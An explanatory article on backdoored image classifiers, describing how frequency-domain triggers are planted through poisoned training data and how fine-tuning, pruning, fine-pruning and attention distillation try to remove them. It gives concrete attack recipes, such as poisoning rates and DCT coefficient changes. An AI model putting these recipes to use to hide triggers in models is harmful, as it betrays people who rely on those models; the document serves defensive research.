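# Fine-tuning and pruning as defences against neural network backdoors with frequency-domain triggers

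## Backdoored networks and what a defender can do after training

A backdoor in a neural network is a behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the network does its ordinary job about as well as one without a backdoor. Backdoors are a practical worry because many people who rely on a neural network downloaded it already trained or paid an outside firm to train it.

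A defender who suspects that a trained network has a backdoor can try to repair the network by changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) until the trigger stops working. Two long-standing methods are fine-tuning, which trains the network further on data known to be clean, and pruning, which permanently disables some of its parts. Researchers developed both methods against conspicuous triggers, such as stickers on traffic signs. An attacker can also use a frequency-domain trigger, which slightly changes the mix of coarse and fine patterns that makes up an image. Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning and pruning remove backdoors of this kind.

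### A white square in the corner

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs, 32 pixels by 32, in ten classes such as frog, truck and aeroplane. Suppose an attacker takes 5,000 of its 50,000 training images, paints a white square in the bottom-right corner of each, and relabels them all "aeroplane". The square is three pixels by three, so it covers nine of the 1,024 pixels in each image. The attacker then trains an image classifier on all 50,000 images in the normal way. Training adjusts the weights to predict the labels, and the square is the one thing the altered images share, so the network learns to associate it with the label "aeroplane". The finished network can tell frogs from trucks, but it also classifies almost anything with a white square in that corner as an aeroplane.

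*Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this set-up as one of its test cases. The target class, the label the attacker wants triggered images to receive, is "aeroplane". The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that carry the trigger, is 10%. This is the top of the range in the public benchmark *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which runs from 0.1% to 10%, or 50 to 5,000 altered images on CIFAR-10.

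The square is called the BadNets patch, after the work that introduced this kind of attack, although the original triggers looked a little different. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) put one or more bright pixels in the corner of handwritten digits and pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on photographs of American traffic signs. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, and their network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

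The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to alter and relabel training images. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also lists attacks that leave every label correct and attacks that edit the weights of a finished network directly. A defender who never saw the training receives only a file of weights and cannot see which kind of attack was used.

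### Why an accuracy test misses it

Researchers evaluate a backdoored network by its clean accuracy and its attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy is its accuracy on test inputs without a trigger. ASR is the share of triggered test inputs that it assigns to the target class, such as "aeroplane". Song and colleagues exclude images that really are aeroplanes when they measure ASR. A tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set belongs to the target class, so if those images counted, even a network without a backdoor would have an ASR of about 10%.

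A good attack keeps both clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) high. With the white square and a 10% poisoning rate, the CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 90.96% and an ASR of 94.51%. A second network, which classifies German traffic signs, had a clean accuracy of 97.51% and an ASR of 94.81%.

A buyer who tests the network on held-out images measures only its clean accuracy, because none of those images carries the trigger. In the digit experiments of Gu and colleagues, the backdoored networks' error rates on clean images were at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without a backdoor, and some were slightly lower. Ordinary corruption of the training data is much easier to notice. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) compares the two on handwritten digits, using logistic regression, a very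 simple classifier. Random wrong labels on 20% of the training images cut its accuracy from 90.05% to 83.00%. A white-square backdoor in the same share of images cut it only to 89.80%, while the ASR reached 98.84%.

A backdoor does sometimes lower accuracy, though. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) trained pairs of CIFAR-10 networks with the same recipe and random seed. One network in each pair got the full number of BadNets images, and its twin got at most ten, too few to install a backdoor. Over eleven pairs, the backdoored networks were 2.06 points less accurate on average. This drop is detectable in principle, but the buyer has no twin to compare with. Clean CIFAR-10 classifiers in Wu and colleagues' benchmark range from 92.09% to 96.56% accuracy depending on their architecture alone, so a shortfall of two points could easily come from the choice of architecture or a slightly worse training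 schedule.

### What the defender has, and what repair means

The defender is usually described as a user who outsources training. The user sends a network design and a training set to an outside trainer, who returns the trained weights. The user accepts them if they are accurate enough on a private validation set. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) assumes that the attacker has complete control over training, can even set weights by hand, and lacks access only to the validation set. In the other common case, the user downloads a trained network from a public repository and may never see the training data.

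In both cases the defender can read and change every weight. The defender also has a clean set, a modest number of trusted examples without triggers. Song and colleagues allow 5% of the size of the training set, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. That is far too few to train a network of similar quality from scratch, so the defender has a strong reason to repair the existing one. In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) call a clean holdout set a standard assumption of the field. They have more reservations about the many methods that need clean examples from the original training data, which someone who has only downloaded a model is unlikely to have. It would be more realistic to assume that the defender has new images of the same kind.

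The defender does not know the trigger or the target class, and often does not know whether there is a backdoor at all, so the defender cannot compute the ASR. Every ASR in the research literature comes from someone who planted the trigger and can therefore add it to test images. A real defender has to repair the network while monitoring clean accuracy, without knowing whether the ASR is falling. Liu and colleagues note that under their own pruning method, the backdoor fails abruptly once enough neurons are removed, and the defender cannot tell when this happens.

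Repair is one of several defences against backdoors. Someone who holds the training data can look for poisoned examples and remove them before training, but this doesn't help once the network is finished and the data are out of reach. A defender can also inspect the finished network for a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, for instance, searches for the smallest change that makes the network assign images of all kinds to a given class, and flags the network if some class needs a suspiciously small change. The buyer can then reject the network, but detection doesn't repair it. Alternatively, the owner can leave the network unchanged and screen its inputs. STRIP, for example, perturbs each incoming image in several ways and checks whether the prediction stays unusually constant, as it would if a trigger were determining it. The backdoor remains, so the screening has to run for as long as the network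 is in use.

Repair, by contrast, changes the weights, aiming to produce a network that needs no further protection. The approaches overlap in practice, since some repair methods first use a detection method to reconstruct the trigger. But a frequency-domain trigger that evades input screening may or may not survive fine-tuning, so results for one defence don't establish whether the other works.

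### The parts of a network

The arguments about repair turn on a few pieces of machinery. A network is a stack of layers, and each layer computes

a = φ(Wx + b)

where x is the output of the layer before, W and b are weights, and φ is a simple non-linear function. The numbers in a are the layer's activations. The usual choice of φ is the ReLU, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron, meaning one unit of a layer, is therefore active on some inputs and dormant on others, where its output is exactly zero.

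Most image classifiers are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a small block of weights, called a filter, across the image and records how strongly each position matches it. The resulting map is called a channel. One channel might respond to vertical edges wherever they occur and another to patches of green, and later layers combine these channels into ones that respond to wheels or beaks. Pruning usually removes whole channels, and pruning "neurons" in a convolutional layer generally means the same thing in papers.

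Batch normalisation is a step that many networks insert between a convolution and its ReLU. It rescales each channel separately:

y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the channel's average and spread, and γ and β are a learned scale and shift. During training, μ and σ come from the current batch of images. The network also keeps running averages of them, which it uses after training. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore changes γ and β as well as the filters, and it can replace the stored averages with ones that reflect the clean set.

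Training proceeds in small steps, each of which moves every weight in the direction that would reduce the error on the current batch. The learning rate sets how far the weights move. Fine-tuning at a low learning rate leaves them close to their starting values, while a high rate can move them much further, with some risk to clean accuracy. One pass through the data is called an epoch.

Most of the experiments use a small set of datasets and networks. The datasets include CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images, and GTSRB, the German traffic sign benchmark, which has 43 classes, 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images. The usual network is ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers of weights and shortcut connections that carry a signal past some of them. PreAct-ResNet18 is a close variant that puts the normalisation and the ReLU before each convolution. The networks and images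 are tiny by current standards, which makes it practical for a laboratory to train and attack hundreds of networks.

### The trace a patch leaves

In their backdoored digit classifiers, Gu and colleagues found some first-layer filters that appeared to do nothing except recognise the trigger. The traffic-sign networks had no such filters in their first layer, perhaps because the sticker appeared at many sizes and angles. However, the last convolutional layer of one of these networks had three distinct groups of neurons that fired only when the sticker was present. These findings shaped much of the later work.

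In a further experiment, a user adapted a backdoored network from American to Swedish signs by retraining the final layers from scratch on clean images and leaving the convolutional layers unchanged. The trigger neurons kept firing. The adapted network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of those with the sticker.

Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in a face recogniser whose trigger was a pair of sunglasses and in a speech recogniser whose trigger was a burst of added noise. They attributed it to spare capacity in the network, which lets the backdoor occupy neurons that ordinary inputs hardly use. If they are right, a defender can find neurons that may carry the backdoor without knowing the trigger, by running clean images through the network and noting which neurons stay dormant. Pruning as a defence started from this observation.

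How well repair works against triggers other than visible patches is much less clear, partly because of what researchers have chosen to test. In the review by Abad and colleagues, nearly 60% of the defences work on a trained network, as repair does. Researchers tested over 73% of all the defences on CIFAR-10 or handwritten digits, and ResNets were the usual architecture. Most of the triggers were plainly visible. The five attacks that the papers used most often all date from 2021 or earlier, and only nine of the 183 papers reported any measure of how well the trigger was hidden.

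Abbasi and colleagues warn that a repair method tuned to compact patches can fail badly against blended or frequency-domain triggers. A white square is a small, sharp feature that resembles almost nothing else in the data, so a few channels can specialise in it. A frequency-domain trigger changes nearly every pixel a little, so the network has to detect it in the same places where it reads the picture itself. This does not prove that the backdoor is also spread through the network, because a trigger's location in the image does not determine where the network stores its response. A few channels could in principle specialise in a faint pattern too. But if they do not, there may be no separate set of neurons to prune, and repair designed around a local, distinct trace may not work.

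## How a trigger can be hidden in the frequencies of an image

A greyscale image is a grid of brightness values, one per pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white. (A colour image is three such grids.) A greyscale image is also a sum of wave patterns, each made of evenly spaced light and dark bands. Knowing how strongly each pattern contributes is enough to rebuild the image exactly. An attacker can therefore add a trigger by strengthening one pattern instead of painting a white square. This spreads the change over the whole image, where it can be too faint for a person to notice.

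### An image as a sum of waves

The frequency of a pattern is the number of times it goes from light to dark and back across the image. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as a sky that darkens towards the top or the broad shape of a truck against a road. Middle frequencies carry contours and coarse texture. The highest frequencies, which alternate from one pixel to the next, carry fine texture, the crispness of edges and camera noise. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) cites the long-known finding that the average strength of a frequency component is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its frequency.

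The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses, computes these strengths. For a block of 32 by 32 pixels it produces 1,024 numbers, called coefficients, one for each wave pattern. Each coefficient is a weighted sum of all the pixels:

X(k₁,k₂) = c(k₁) c(k₂) Σ x(n₁,n₂) cos[π(2n₁+1)k₁/64] cos[π(2n₂+1)k₂/64]

Here x(n₁,n₂) is the brightness of the pixel in row n₁ and column n₂, the sum runs over every pixel, and k₁ and k₂ run from 0 to 31. The product of the two cosines is the wave pattern, with k₁/2 cycles down the block and k₂/2 cycles across it. Index (0,0) gives a uniform grey, and index (31,31) gives a chessboard of single pixels that fades towards the edges of the block. The constant c is √(1/32) for index 0 and √(2/32) for every other index. This scaling makes the transform orthonormal, so a change has the same total size in pixels as in coefficients.

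The inverse transform adds the patterns back together. If someone adds an amount d to a single coefficient, with k₁ and k₂ both above zero, each pixel changes by

Δx(n₁,n₂) = d × (2/32) × cos[π(2n₁+1)k₁/64] cos[π(2n₂+1)k₂/64]

Adding 30 to one coefficient changes each pixel by at most 30 × 2/32, or about 1.9 grey levels out of 255, because a cosine never exceeds 1. The total change, measured by the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), is 30. Turning a four-by-four patch from mid-grey (128) to white (255) changes each of its 16 pixels by 127, which gives a norm of √16 × 127, or 508. By this measure the patch is about 17 times as large a change, even though it leaves 1,008 of the 1,024 pixels unchanged.

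The faint wave also survives when a computer rounds the image's pixels to whole grey levels. The rounding errors are small and irregular, so they spread across all 1,024 coefficients and typically shift each by only about 0.3.

Papers often report the size of a change as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). This is 10 log₁₀(255²/M) decibels, where M is the average squared change per pixel. A higher PSNR means a fainter change. The single coefficient in the example gives a PSNR of about 49 decibels, and the patch gives about 24.

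### The frequencies in an ordinary patch

A white square can also be described in terms of frequencies. Because it is small and has sharp edges, it contains waves of nearly every frequency, which reinforce one another inside the square and cancel out everywhere else. Zeng and colleagues computed the average DCT of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 photographs of faces, with and without eight triggers from earlier attacks. All eight triggers, some visible and some optimised to be hard to see, left strong high-frequency traces that the clean images lacked. Even blending a second photograph faintly into the first had this effect, probably because neighbouring pixels vary more in a mixture of two unrelated pictures.

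The traces are easy to detect. Zeng and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the DCTs of clean images from those of images they had altered with random blocks, noise, shadows and blends. It detected 98.5% of triggered images on average, although its training data included none of the triggers. For the white square on CIFAR-10, it detected 90.5%, while a comparable classifier that used the pixels directly detected only 1.4%.

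The detector worked less well on new data. A version trained on CIFAR-10 still caught 99.6% of white squares on German traffic signs, but its overall accuracy of 68% implies that it also flagged about 63% of the clean signs. Further training with 100 clean signs and 100 altered copies raised the accuracy to 89%.

A patch changes only a few pixels but affects nearly all frequencies, including high ones, so high-frequency content does not make a trigger a frequency-domain trigger. Changing a single DCT coefficient alters one frequency, and that change spreads across nearly all pixels.

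### Five designs

An early example is a pattern of stripes. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, added a sine wave to images of traffic signs:

v(i,j) = Δ sin(2πjf/m)

Here i and j are the pixel's row and column, m is the number of columns, f is the number of cycles and Δ is the strength. With Δ = 20 and f = 6, the wave forms six vertical bands. This trigger is called SIG. On a 32 by 32 grid its norm is about 453, nearly as large as the white patch's, but no pixel changes by more than 20 grey levels. Barni and colleagues describe the trigger as almost invisible. For handwritten digits they used a ramp that brightens slowly from left to right, which is hard to notice against a plain dark background. The ramp did not suit traffic signs, because the richer texture of those images made it hard for a network to detect.

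*Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021) defined a trigger directly in DCT coefficients. The attack, FTrojan, adds a fixed amount to one middle-frequency coefficient, at index (15,15), and one high-frequency coefficient, at (31,31). It changes the channels that carry colour rather than brightness, because human eyes are less sensitive to small shifts in colour. This adds the same faint grid of pixel changes to every image. On CIFAR-10, with a trigger strength of 30 and a poisoning rate of 5%, the ASR was 99.97%. Clean accuracy was 86.05%, compared with 87.12% for a network without a backdoor.

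FTrojan's frequencies are fixed in advance. In *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*, Hammoud and Ghanem (2021) instead chose frequencies to which a clean network was sensitive. They disturbed test images with one Fourier wave at a time and recorded the network's error rate for each. Their trigger sets the most sensitive components to fixed values, within a limit on the average size of the change. It covers about 10% of all components for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The trigger overwrites the components' original values, so the pixel changes differ from image to image. The attack success rate was 99.44% at a poisoning rate of 1%.

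The Fourier transform describes each wave by its amplitude, or strength, and its phase, which fixes where its light and dark bands fall. The phases hold much of a picture's layout, while the amplitudes hold more of its overall tone and texture. *FIBA* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) used this to attack networks that analyse medical images. It mixes a small share of another picture's low-frequency amplitudes into an image but keeps the image's own phases. Outlines stay in place, so the attack also works on networks that trace the edge of a tumour, a task that a trigger could spoil by damaging local structure. On photographs of skin lesions, the attack success rate was 99.53%, and accuracy on clean images was 85.43%, compared with 86.15% for an unattacked network.

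Zeng and colleagues also wanted a trigger without high-frequency traces. They first tried blurring ordinary patches and photographs, but the five resulting triggers averaged only 75.54% ASR and 76.29% clean accuracy. They then searched for a smooth pattern that pushed an already trained classifier towards one class, filtering out high frequencies at every step. The resulting LF trigger had an ASR of 97.25% at a poisoning rate of 10%, with clean accuracy of 84.54%, compared with 85.50% for the unattacked network. Images with this trigger have much the same frequency spectrum as natural photographs.

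The table compares the five signals. The PSNR figures come from a CIFAR-10 comparison by Hammoud and Ghanem, who took the SIG figure from an earlier paper and did not include LF.

| Trigger | Frequencies | How the change varies between images | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | One middle frequency, in one direction | Same stripes in every image | 25.1 |
| FTrojan | One middle and one high, in colour | Same pattern in every image | 41.0 |
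| Hammoud and Ghanem | Those to which a clean network is most sensitive | Depends on the image | 43.2 |
| FIBA | Low | Depends on the image | 19.4 |
| LF | Low | Same smooth pattern, apart from rescaling | Not included |

A white patch had a PSNR of 25.7 in the same comparison, so SIG changes the image about as much as a patch does, and FIBA changes it more. PSNR is a poor guide to visibility because it scores a gentle shift in shading the same as a conspicuous mark of the same total size. Some frequency-domain triggers are tiny changes, while others are large but spread out, so if they survive repair, faintness cannot explain it in every case.

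### Why networks learn these signals

Wang, Yao and colleagues moved FTrojan's trigger to other coefficients, keeping its strength at 30. The ASR depended heavily on the frequency:

| Index | ASR on CIFAR-10 (%) | ASR on German traffic signs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| (2,6) | 84.16 | 81.49 |
| (4,4) | 70.85 | 44.71 |
| (8,8) | 13.72 | 77.11 |
| (8,20) | 96.91 | 94.63 |
| (12,12) | 90.36 | 96.65 |
| (12,16) | 99.36 | 91.75 |
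| (20,20) | 99.71 | 95.21 |
| (24,24) | 99.58 | 94.27 |
| (28,28) | 99.94 | 98.73 |

On CIFAR-10 the trigger mostly failed at (8,8) and worked over 99% of the time at the high indices. Results at the low indices were erratic. The trigger worked much better at the lowest indices than at (8,8) on CIFAR-10, while on traffic signs its weakest result was at (4,4). Some of this may be chance variation between training runs, since the table gives only one figure per setting.

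The arithmetic of the DCT plausibly explains the overall trend. A DCT coefficient is a weighted sum of pixels, and network layers also compute weighted sums. A small filter whose weights alternate in sign responds to a fine chessboard pattern wherever it occurs, and later layers can add up these weak responses across the whole image. In most photographs the coefficient at (28,28) is close to zero, so adding 30 to it makes a noticeable difference. Low-frequency coefficients are large and vary greatly between images, so the same change is hard to distinguish from normal variation.

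Experiments confirm that networks without backdoors can use frequencies people barely notice. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues trained and tested classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, after removing everything but the high frequencies. The images looked almost empty, but accuracy was still about 50%. They also found that an ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10 was highly sensitive to added waves at all but the lowest frequencies. In a similar test in the appendix to *AugMix* (2019), single high-frequency waves raised the error rate above 80%. In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* (2017), Jo and Bengio filtered images in ways that changed the images' frequency statistics but left the objects recognisable. Accuracy differed by up to 28% between test sets,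 so the networks had learned more than the shapes of the objects.

In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) found that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with ordinary labels learned the low-frequency content of the images first and gradually added the rest. They suggest that this is because low frequencies predict the labels better. In one of their comparisons, a network trained only on low-frequency content classified 75.16% of normal test images correctly. A network trained only on the remaining high-frequency content classified 9.97% correctly, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

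Poisoning changes which frequencies are useful for classification, because a trigger that always appears with the target label predicts that label well at any frequency. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) reports that networks trained on synthetic images first learned the most distinctive frequencies, whether high or low. The LF trigger fits this account, since its ASR reached about 95% within one epoch, when the network's accuracy on the training data was still below 30%.

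A network learns a trigger more easily at frequencies it is already sensitive to, but this sensitivity is not essential. Hammoud and Ghanem compared triggers at different frequencies on ImageNet at a poisoning rate of 1%. The most sensitive frequencies gave an ASR of 87.74%, two random selections gave 54% and 57%, and two selections of the least sensitive gave 23% and 0.3%. When they doubled the poisoning rate, the ASR of the last selection rose from 0.3% to 92.81%. This selection changed the image much more than the others did, so the network could evidently learn a signal at frequencies it had previously ignored if the signal was strong enough and there were enough poisoned examples.

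How easily a network learns the backdoor also depends on its design. With 0.4% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Hammoud and Ghanem measured an ASR of 99.34% for a wide ResNet and 1.62% for VGG19, an older design without shortcut connections. With 1% poisoned, the ASR for VGG19 rose to 99.39%. They suggest that a faint signal becomes diluted as it passes through many layers, and that shortcuts help to preserve it.

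### Filtering the input

A trigger that depends on particular frequencies is vulnerable to anything that removes them. JPEG compression divides an image into small blocks, computes the DCT of each block and rounds the coefficients, most coarsely at high frequencies, so a faint high-frequency wave may round to zero. When Hammoud and Ghanem applied 20% JPEG compression to triggered CIFAR-10 images before classifying them, the ASR of their own attack dropped almost to zero. An autoencoder, a network that converts an image into a compact code and reconstructs it, was about as effective.

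An attacker who expects such filtering can also train the network on compressed copies of the triggered images. Hammoud and Ghanem found that a network trained this way kept an ASR above 80% even beyond 25% compression. By that point clean accuracy had fallen by 10%, so a defender who compressed harder would sacrifice considerable accuracy on clean images.

Low-frequency triggers are harder to remove to begin with. Hammoud and Ghanem note that compression and autoencoders usually leave FIBA's low-frequency content in place, since removing it would also remove much of the picture. Wang, Yao and colleagues describe a trade-off for attackers. A high-frequency trigger is hard to see but easy to filter out, while a low-frequency trigger survives smoothing but becomes visible if it is too strong. FTrojan combines a middle and a high frequency as a compromise.

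Filtering images before training can also keep the network from learning the backdoor properly. Wang, Yao and colleagues applied several filters to FTrojan's training data. A light Gaussian blur reduced the ASR on CIFAR-10 to 26.38%, but clean accuracy fell by 17.40 percentage points. BM3D, a more elaborate noise filter, reduced the ASR to 15.84% and lowered clean accuracy by only 4.78 points. In *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, Li, Chen and Chen (2026) compressed both clean and poisoned images before training a ResNet-18. FTrojan's ASR was then 12.53% on CIFAR-10 and 30.61% on traffic signs, while clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 92.21%. Anyone who assembles a training set from compressed files may therefore block some of these attacks unintentionally. This does not help a defender who receives a network that an attacker has already trained on uncompressed images.

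That defender can still filter the inputs. Filtering disables the trigger but, like input screening, leaves the weights unchanged, so experiments on repair have to present the trigger at full strength. Saving triggered test images as JPEGs before feeding them to the network can lower the ASR even though the backdoor is intact.

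## How fine-tuning and pruning are used to remove backdoors

In 2018, Liu and colleagues tested fine-tuning, pruning and a combination of the two. Most later repair methods build on one of these options, adding steps meant to change parts of the network that ordinary training on clean images leaves unchanged.

### Plain fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is ordinary training that starts from the attacker's weights instead of random ones. The defender minimises the average loss on the clean set:

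L(w) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Here w stands for all the weights, xᵢ is one of the N clean images, yᵢ is its correct label and f(xᵢ; w) is the network's output. The loss ℓ is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. For each batch of images the defender computes the gradient ∇L, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the loss, and moves the weights the other way:

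w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here η is the learning rate. The *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists the benchmark's default fine-tuning settings as 5% of the training data, 100 epochs and batches of 256. On CIFAR-10 this comes to about 1,000 steps, compared with about 39,000 in the original training. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet, an early image network, in under an hour, whereas training it from scratch can take more than six days.

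The clean set contains no triggered images, so the fine-tuning loss is the same whether or not the network responds to the trigger. The defender relies on the backdoor weakening as a side effect of changes to the weights.

Fine-tuning sometimes removes a backdoor. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned backdoored CIFAR-10 networks on 5% of the training data. The attack success rate (ASR) of the BadNets patch fell from 93.79% to 1.70%. But the ASR of Blended, a trigger that mixes a faint Hello Kitty picture into the whole image, fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%.

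### A channel that fine-tuning cannot reach

To see how a backdoor can survive, suppose that one ReLU channel feeds directly into the class scores, from which the network computes its class probabilities. The channel's output is 0 on every clean image and 3 on every triggered one. Its outgoing weight to the target class, "aeroplane", is 4, so the trigger adds 3 × 4 = 12 to the aeroplane score. Probabilities depend on the exponentials of the scores, so this multiplies the odds of "aeroplane" by e¹², or about 163,000.

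For an outgoing weight u and a channel output h, the gradient on one image is

∂ℓ/∂u = (p − t) × h

where p is the probability the network gives to "aeroplane", and t is 1 if the image really is an aeroplane and 0 if not. On clean images h is 0, so the gradient is 0 too. The weights that lead into the channel have no gradient either, because a ReLU is flat wherever its input is negative. Fine-tuning with this rule leaves the whole channel as the attacker made it, however many epochs it runs.

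Pruning the channel sets its output to 0 for every input. Predictions on clean images don't change, because the channel's output was already 0 on them, but triggered images lose their 12 extra points.

Real training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whether or not its channel is active. The benchmark sets weight decay to 0.0005 and momentum to 0.9. Momentum carries over part of each earlier step, which makes the effect of a constant update about ten times as large. At a constant learning rate of 0.01, 1,000 steps then shrink an otherwise unchanged weight by about 5%. If the channel's incoming weights and bias shrink by the same proportion, its contribution to the aeroplane score falls from 12 to about 10.9. At a learning rate of 0.1, it would fall to about 4.4. A high learning rate can therefore weaken even a dormant channel. Super-fine-tuning,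 which raises and lowers the learning rate repeatedly, deliberately uses high rates.

Batch normalisation can activate a dormant channel. Suppose that before normalisation, the channel's value is 10 on triggered images and normally distributed on clean images, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a tenth of the attacker's training images carry the trigger, the overall mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 3.1. With a learned scale of 1.3 and shift of −0.7, the channel outputs about 3 on triggered images and stays at zero on more than 99% of clean ones.

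Fine-tuning batches contain only clean images, so their average is 0 and their spread is 1. With the same scale and shift, the channel is now active on about 30% of clean images and has gradients again. Its output on triggered images also rises to about 12, so the change strengthens the backdoor before training begins to weaken it. Normalisation also cancels most of the effect of weight decay on the filter, because rescaling the filter rescales the average and spread too. Weight decay therefore acts mainly through the learned scale and shift.

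Real backdoors are rarely as simple as this channel. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the Blended network, the 512 channels of its last convolutional layer hardly changed. The gradients were tiny, and about the same size for the channels that responded most to the trigger as for the rest. If dormancy alone were the cause, the backdoor channels would have had smaller gradients. Zhu and colleagues suggest instead that the network already fitted the clean images so well that there was little to correct.

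Wu and colleagues found support for this in an attack that alters images without changing their labels. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the backdoored network was already 99% accurate on the clean images set aside for fine-tuning, and fine-tuning barely changed its activations. With 10% poisoned, it was 92% accurate on those images, and fine-tuning changed its activations much more. So heavier poisoning can make a backdoor easier to remove. The two explanations are compatible, and *BAN* (2024) still relies on the dormancy explanation, arguing that clean data cannot remove a backdoor it does not activate. It therefore adds harmful noise to the neurons during fine-tuning.

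### Pruning by activity on clean images

Liu and colleagues' pruning method looks for the backdoor in channels that are dormant on clean inputs. The defender runs clean validation images through the network and records each channel's average activation in the last convolutional layer. They then remove channels one at a time, starting with the least active, and check accuracy after each removal, stopping when it falls below a preset limit. Liu and colleagues prune only the last convolutional layer because channels there respond to fewer things, so removing one has a larger effect on the network's behaviour.

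Pruning needs no training, only the ability to run the network. In practice it has three rough phases. The defender first removes channels that neither clean nor triggered inputs use, which has no effect. Next, the defender removes channels that only the trigger uses, and the attack success rate (ASR) drops. Finally, the defender starts removing channels that clean inputs need, accuracy falls, and the defender stops pruning.

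They tested it on three backdoored networks:

- The face recogniser, a DeepID network, distinguished 1,283 people with 100 images each. Liu and colleagues superimposed a particular pair of sunglasses on the faces of 180 people and relabelled them as the target person. The network reached 97.8% clean accuracy and an ASR of 100%.
- The speech recogniser, an AlexNet, identified spoken digits. To 3,000 training recordings they added 300 containing a noise pattern, each labelled as the next digit up. Clean accuracy was 99% and the ASR was 77%.
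- The traffic-sign detector, a Faster R-CNN, sorted American signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They added a copy of every one of the 6,889 training images with a Post-it note on the sign and a random wrong label. Clean accuracy was 85% and the ASR was 99.2%.

The traffic-sign attack had no target class, so its attack success rate is the share of clean accuracy that the trigger removes. Any mistake on a triggered sign counts as a success for the attacker, which makes the rate harder to reduce.

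When pruning continued until clean accuracy had dropped by about four points, the ASR fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. It fell abruptly only after 68% to 82% of the channels in the last convolutional layer had been removed. Removing half of them would have left the backdoor working, with almost no loss of accuracy.

An attacker who anticipates pruning can defeat pruning alone by training the backdoor into channels that clean inputs also use.

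### Fine-pruning

Fine-pruning prunes the network, then fine-tunes it. Pruning removes channels that fine-tuning cannot change, and fine-tuning recovers lost accuracy and adjusts any backdoor channels that clean images also activate. Liu and colleagues compared fine-pruning with fine-tuning alone. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then ASR, in per cent. The starting figures differ by up to about one percentage point from those in the pruning test.

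| Network | Attacker | No repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 97.8 / 100.0 | 97.8 / 0.0 | 97.8 / 0.0 |
| Faces | Anticipates pruning | 97.4 / 99.8 | 97.8 / 0.0 | 97.7 / 0.0 |
| Speech | Ordinary | 99.0 / 77.0 | 99.0 / 43.5 | 98.8 / 2.0 |
| Speech | Anticipates pruning | 98.8 / 78.0 | 98.8 / 52.0 | 98.6 / 0.0 |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 84.9 / 99.1 | 85.7 / 92.1 | 87.3 / 28.8 |
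| Traffic signs | Anticipates pruning | 82.0 / 89.9 | 87.2 / 41.9 | 87.4 / 36.6 |

The strongest evidence for combining pruning and fine-tuning comes from the speech network. Pruning alone left an attack success rate of 13% and fine-tuning alone left 43.5%, but together they left 2%. On the face network, fine-tuning alone removed the backdoor completely. The theory that backdoors rely on dormant channels doesn't easily explain this result, because fine-tuning should have had little effect on a backdoor that relied entirely on them.

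Zhu and colleagues later tested the two steps separately on CIFAR-10, and their results don't fit the 2018 account, in which pruning removes the backdoor. Against the Blended trigger, pruning alone left an ASR of 99.31%, fine-tuning alone left 82.22%, and fine-pruning left 8.32%. Pruning had cut clean accuracy from 93.44% to 81.25%, which plausibly gave fine-tuning more errors to correct and so made it move the weights further. If so, pruning helps partly by damaging the network, even when it removes the wrong channels.

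### Copying the attention of a fine-tuned teacher

In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) proposed fine-tuning two copies of the backdoored network. The defender fine-tunes the first copy on the clean set in the ordinary way, then freezes it as a "teacher". The defender then fine-tunes the second copy, the "student", on the same images while also training it to respond to the same regions of each image as the teacher does.

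To measure where a layer responds, neural attention distillation (NAD) squares the activations and adds them up over the channels at each position:

A(F) = Σ |Fᵢ|²

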